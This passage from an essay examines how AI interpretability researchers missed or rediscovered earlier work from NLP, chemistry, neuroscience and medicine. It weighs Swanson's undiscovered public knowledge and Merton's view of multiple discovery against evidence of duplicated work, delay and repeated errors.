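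Some readers thought Casper had overstated these parallels. One replied that toy problems have often led to theories that help with real ones, so the difficulty of program synthesis doesn't make small circuits a dead end. Casper accepted the general point but saw no clear trend towards competitive engineering after six years of research on circuits. Another reader argued that deception is harder to define than a trojan and need not cause such drastic changes in behaviour. Others agreed with Casper and added examples. One of them cited a safety researcher's framework for causality. When asked where academics had already published it, this reader explained that the academic framework was different and only the underlying question was the same, which is a much weaker criticism than saying the researcher had reinvented existing work.

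### Two communities studying language models

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two groups came to study the same models separately. In 2016 NLP researchers began publishing analyses of what networks learn about grammar, and in 2018 they held their first dedicated workshop. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish research on circuits from saliency maps, which dominated the study of image models but which researchers increasingly doubted. His approach was new for image models, but when his group turned to language models a year later, NLP researchers already had five years of work on probes, attention and single neurons.

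The newer community mostly kept to blogs, forums and invitation-only workshops until mid-2023, and some of its members opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know the community existed, and its members may have assumed that those researchers were absent from the forums because they were not interested.

When the newer community began publishing at conferences, it drew complaints that it was rediscovering earlier work. One NLP researcher joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Nanda's popular guide to the field credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. They also note that the community's original distinction between its methods and saliency maps did not last, because attribution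 patching also uses gradients.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newer community with bringing money, energy and students to a subject that had struggled for an audience, and with going beyond earlier NLP research on single attention heads by studying how pairs of heads work together. The groups have since moved closer together. Saphra co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which compares recent work on circuits to research from the 1990s that turned recurrent networks into finite-state automata, simple machines that switch between a fixed set of states.

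AI safety researchers also work mostly apart from those who study AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. However, this figure measures co-authorship, and people who never collaborate may still read each other's work.

### Why researchers missed earlier work

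Differences in vocabulary probably explain more of the missing citations than anything else. Chemists write about rotational ambiguity and AI researchers write about feature instability, so someone who searches for their own field's term finds only that field's papers.

Place of publication made the lack of citation worse. Garson described his algorithm in a computing magazine, and the chemists and ecologists published in their own fields' journals, which were not aimed at people who build image classifiers. *Mechanistic?* cites an analysis of the papers at a leading machine learning conference in 2020, which found that over three times as many referred to the main computer vision conference as to any NLP conference. It is unsurprising that machine learning researchers who paid so little attention to NLP, a neighbouring branch of AI, also missed work in chemistry journals.

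Some of the causes are specific to AI safety research. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, emphasises speed. The head of one safety organisation said that even a fast conference takes three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years may see little point in writing for a conference, let alone in reading old journals. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. A small group of like-minded donors also pays for much of the research, and one of the largest is Transformer's own main funder. The distrust was mutual, and Krueger said that until recently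 most academics thought the field "very fringe".

These causes can't explain the clearest cases, because neither Simonyan and colleagues nor Ghorbani and Zou were part of a safety community that told newcomers to skip the literature. The difference in scale is a more likely reason. A method for a dozen properties of a molecule, or for a ten-neuron network, must have looked irrelevant to people working with a million photographs or 17,000 filters, if they came across it at all.

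Some of the uncited work was irrelevant, but research whose methods are impractical may still contain useful findings. For example, the chemists' method of mapping possible solutions doesn't scale to sparse autoencoders, but their finding that a near-perfect fit can give the wrong components applies directly to sparse autoencoders.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

When two fields don't cite each other, useful connections between their findings can go unnoticed, as happened in medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fish oil changes the blood in ways that might help people with Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder triggered by cold. For example, some researchers had reported that an ingredient of fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others had reported abnormally viscous blood in Raynaud's patients. In *Two medical literatures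 that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's disease. The findings in the two groups formed an argument when combined, but the groups did not cite each other. He called such a connection undiscovered public knowledge, because anyone could read both halves of it but apparently nobody had put them together in print.

Two years after Swanson's prediction, researchers at Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 patients. They concluded that it might improve tolerance to cold and delay blood vessel spasms, which Swanson took as support for his method. The trial tested his prediction, but a single small trial is only modest evidence that the treatment works. In 1988, Swanson also proposed, from eleven indirect connections, that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine. Swanson and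 Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, report that more than 12 research groups later found either low magnesium in migraine patients or that taking magnesium helped them.

The two men also wrote software to help find such connections. It lists the words that titles in two sets of articles share, leaves out uninteresting ones, and helps a person follow the rest from one literature to the other. This works in medicine because both literatures use the term "blood viscosity". It would probably do worse between chemistry and AI, where the same mathematics often has different names. The titles of the chemistry paper on reducing "rotational ambiguity" and Paulo and Belrose's paper on features from different training runs share only the word "the".

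Swanson's examples set a high standard for claiming that a missing citation did harm. Two literatures must be relevant to each other but unconnected, combining them must lead to a prediction found in neither, and someone must then test that prediction. Most people who complain about interpretability research show only that the first condition is met.

### The case that rediscovery is normal

The sociologist Robert Merton thought repeated discovery was the ordinary way science works. Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to a problem. Two sociologists had listed about 150 independent discoveries and inventions by 1922, and historians had recorded thousands by the time he wrote. Merton pointed out that his own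 hypothesis was an example, because people had been rediscovering it for centuries.

Merton went further in 1961, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, and suggested that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later made them independently. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested the idea on more than 40 million articles by looking for papers that independently replaced the same earlier reference. Their results support Merton's main argument but not his statistical model, since the distribution of repeat discoveries has a longer tail than the model predicts.

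If Merton is right, AI researchers lost little by not knowing the chemists' index, because someone with backpropagation and an image classifier was bound to reinvent it. The same argument applies to Shapley values, which anyone could take from a game theory textbook.

Warnings about a method are harder to rediscover than the method itself. Deriving a gradient takes an afternoon, but learning when it gives misleading results may take years of applying it to problems with known answers. Researchers do eventually rediscover the warnings, but they may publish mistakes before then.

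### Duplicated work

There is good evidence that researchers have duplicated earlier work, but little evidence that this wasted much effort. The mathematics of the 1991 index fits on one line, and Simonyan and colleagues still had to apply it to photographs. Ghorbani and Zou's main contribution, a way to handle thousands of filters, was new.

The duplication within AI may have been more wasteful, because the groups were working on the same kind of model at almost the same time. One of Casper's readers pointed to academic research on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully describes a complicated one. Safety researchers had developed a closely related test, causal scrubbing, apparently without engaging much with that research. Nobody seems to have estimated how much time such overlaps wasted.

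Independent rediscovery can confirm a fact about the world, but deriving the same equation twice does not show whether it gives the right answer in a new setting. AI researchers did learn something when they found that sparse autoencoders with different random seeds learn different features. The chemists' mathematics shows only that such ambiguity is possible, while the experiments measured how much of it occurs in real models. The researchers could have run these experiments just as well after reading the chemists' work, perhaps with a better idea of what to measure.

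A new framing can also help even when the underlying idea is old. The proposal to reverse-engineer networks circuit by circuit attracted many people who would probably never have joined a subject called probing. Reading widely also takes time. Miller and colleagues count several hundred articles on explanation in the social sciences, written for a different audience, and don't expect AI researchers to read them all. They also praise the research behind LIME, a method that approximates a model near one prediction, even though it cited none of this literature. LIME's developers ran their own experiments on how people judge explanations.

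### Years of delay

The evidence for delay is the weakest, because showing delay requires knowing what researchers would have done with information they didn't have. The possible delay was about a year in two of the cases described earlier, the second modular addition algorithm and compensation in language models.

Probes are a better example of research that citation might have sped up. The neuroscientists' warning about powerful decoders might have led AI researchers to develop control tasks, which train probes on random labels, up to three years earlier. But the test is so simple that the first AI researchers to use probes might have thought of it without the warning.

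Machine learning researchers had known about sparse coding for many years before anyone used it to extract features from a large language model, so knowing about earlier work doesn't guarantee that researchers will apply it quickly.

### Repeated errors

Similarity scores provide the best evidence of harm, because the mistake, the precaution that would have prevented it and the size of its effect are all known. Researchers who left out the neuroscientists' test for chance reported that larger models were converging. When Gröger and colleagues added the test, most of that convergence disappeared from CKA and similar measures. But this line of research had cited the neuroscientists from the start, so a missing citation did not cause the mistake.

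Probes are a similar but less complete case. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, NLP researchers had reported by 2019 that poorly designed probes could appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. The 2025 paper inspired by the dead salmon still needed to show that a scrambled BERT can appear to understand film reviews. That is reasonable evidence that the warning had not spread, but it doesn't identify which published conclusions were wrong. The warning also came from NLP, so researchers could have found it without reading more neuroscience.

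There is suggestive evidence that the lack of citation affected work on sparse autoencoders. Between 2023 and 2025, some AI researchers may have mistaken the features from one training run for the model's own, an error the chemists had warned against. Locatello's 2019 proof about disentanglement, presented at a machine learning conference, contained a similar warning. If machine learning researchers did not apply that proof, citing the chemists' work might not have changed much.

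Other fields have this problem too, as the continued use of Garson's algorithm shows. Transformer's article also cites researchers who fear that studies of "scheming" AI systems are repeating the failures of ape language research fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped for a result read too much into what they saw. Their caution about bias is sensible, but a parallel between two fields is weak evidence that particular AI results are wrong.

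### Tools never tried

Researchers have certainly hardly used some tools, including the measure of interaction from lesion research, encoding models and the search for saddle points. There may be good reasons for this, so it is unknown whether the neglect has done any harm. The value of an untried tool is still a hypothesis, as the benefit of Swanson's fish oil was before the trial.

The two trials so far, the multi-lesion study of Mixtral and the study that grouped attention heads by their activity, have had modest results. Neither has yet produced a tool that clearly works better than those safety researchers already have. But both are recent, and the Mixtral study left out the interaction measure.

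The closest parallel to Swanson's method would be the three-way analysis suggested earlier, which combines Kruskal's theorem with activations from a model's saved training stages. If features change only in strength, each at its own rate, the analysis should find the same features from any random seed. This prediction could be tested without training a new language model, because models such as Pythia-1B already have saved stages.
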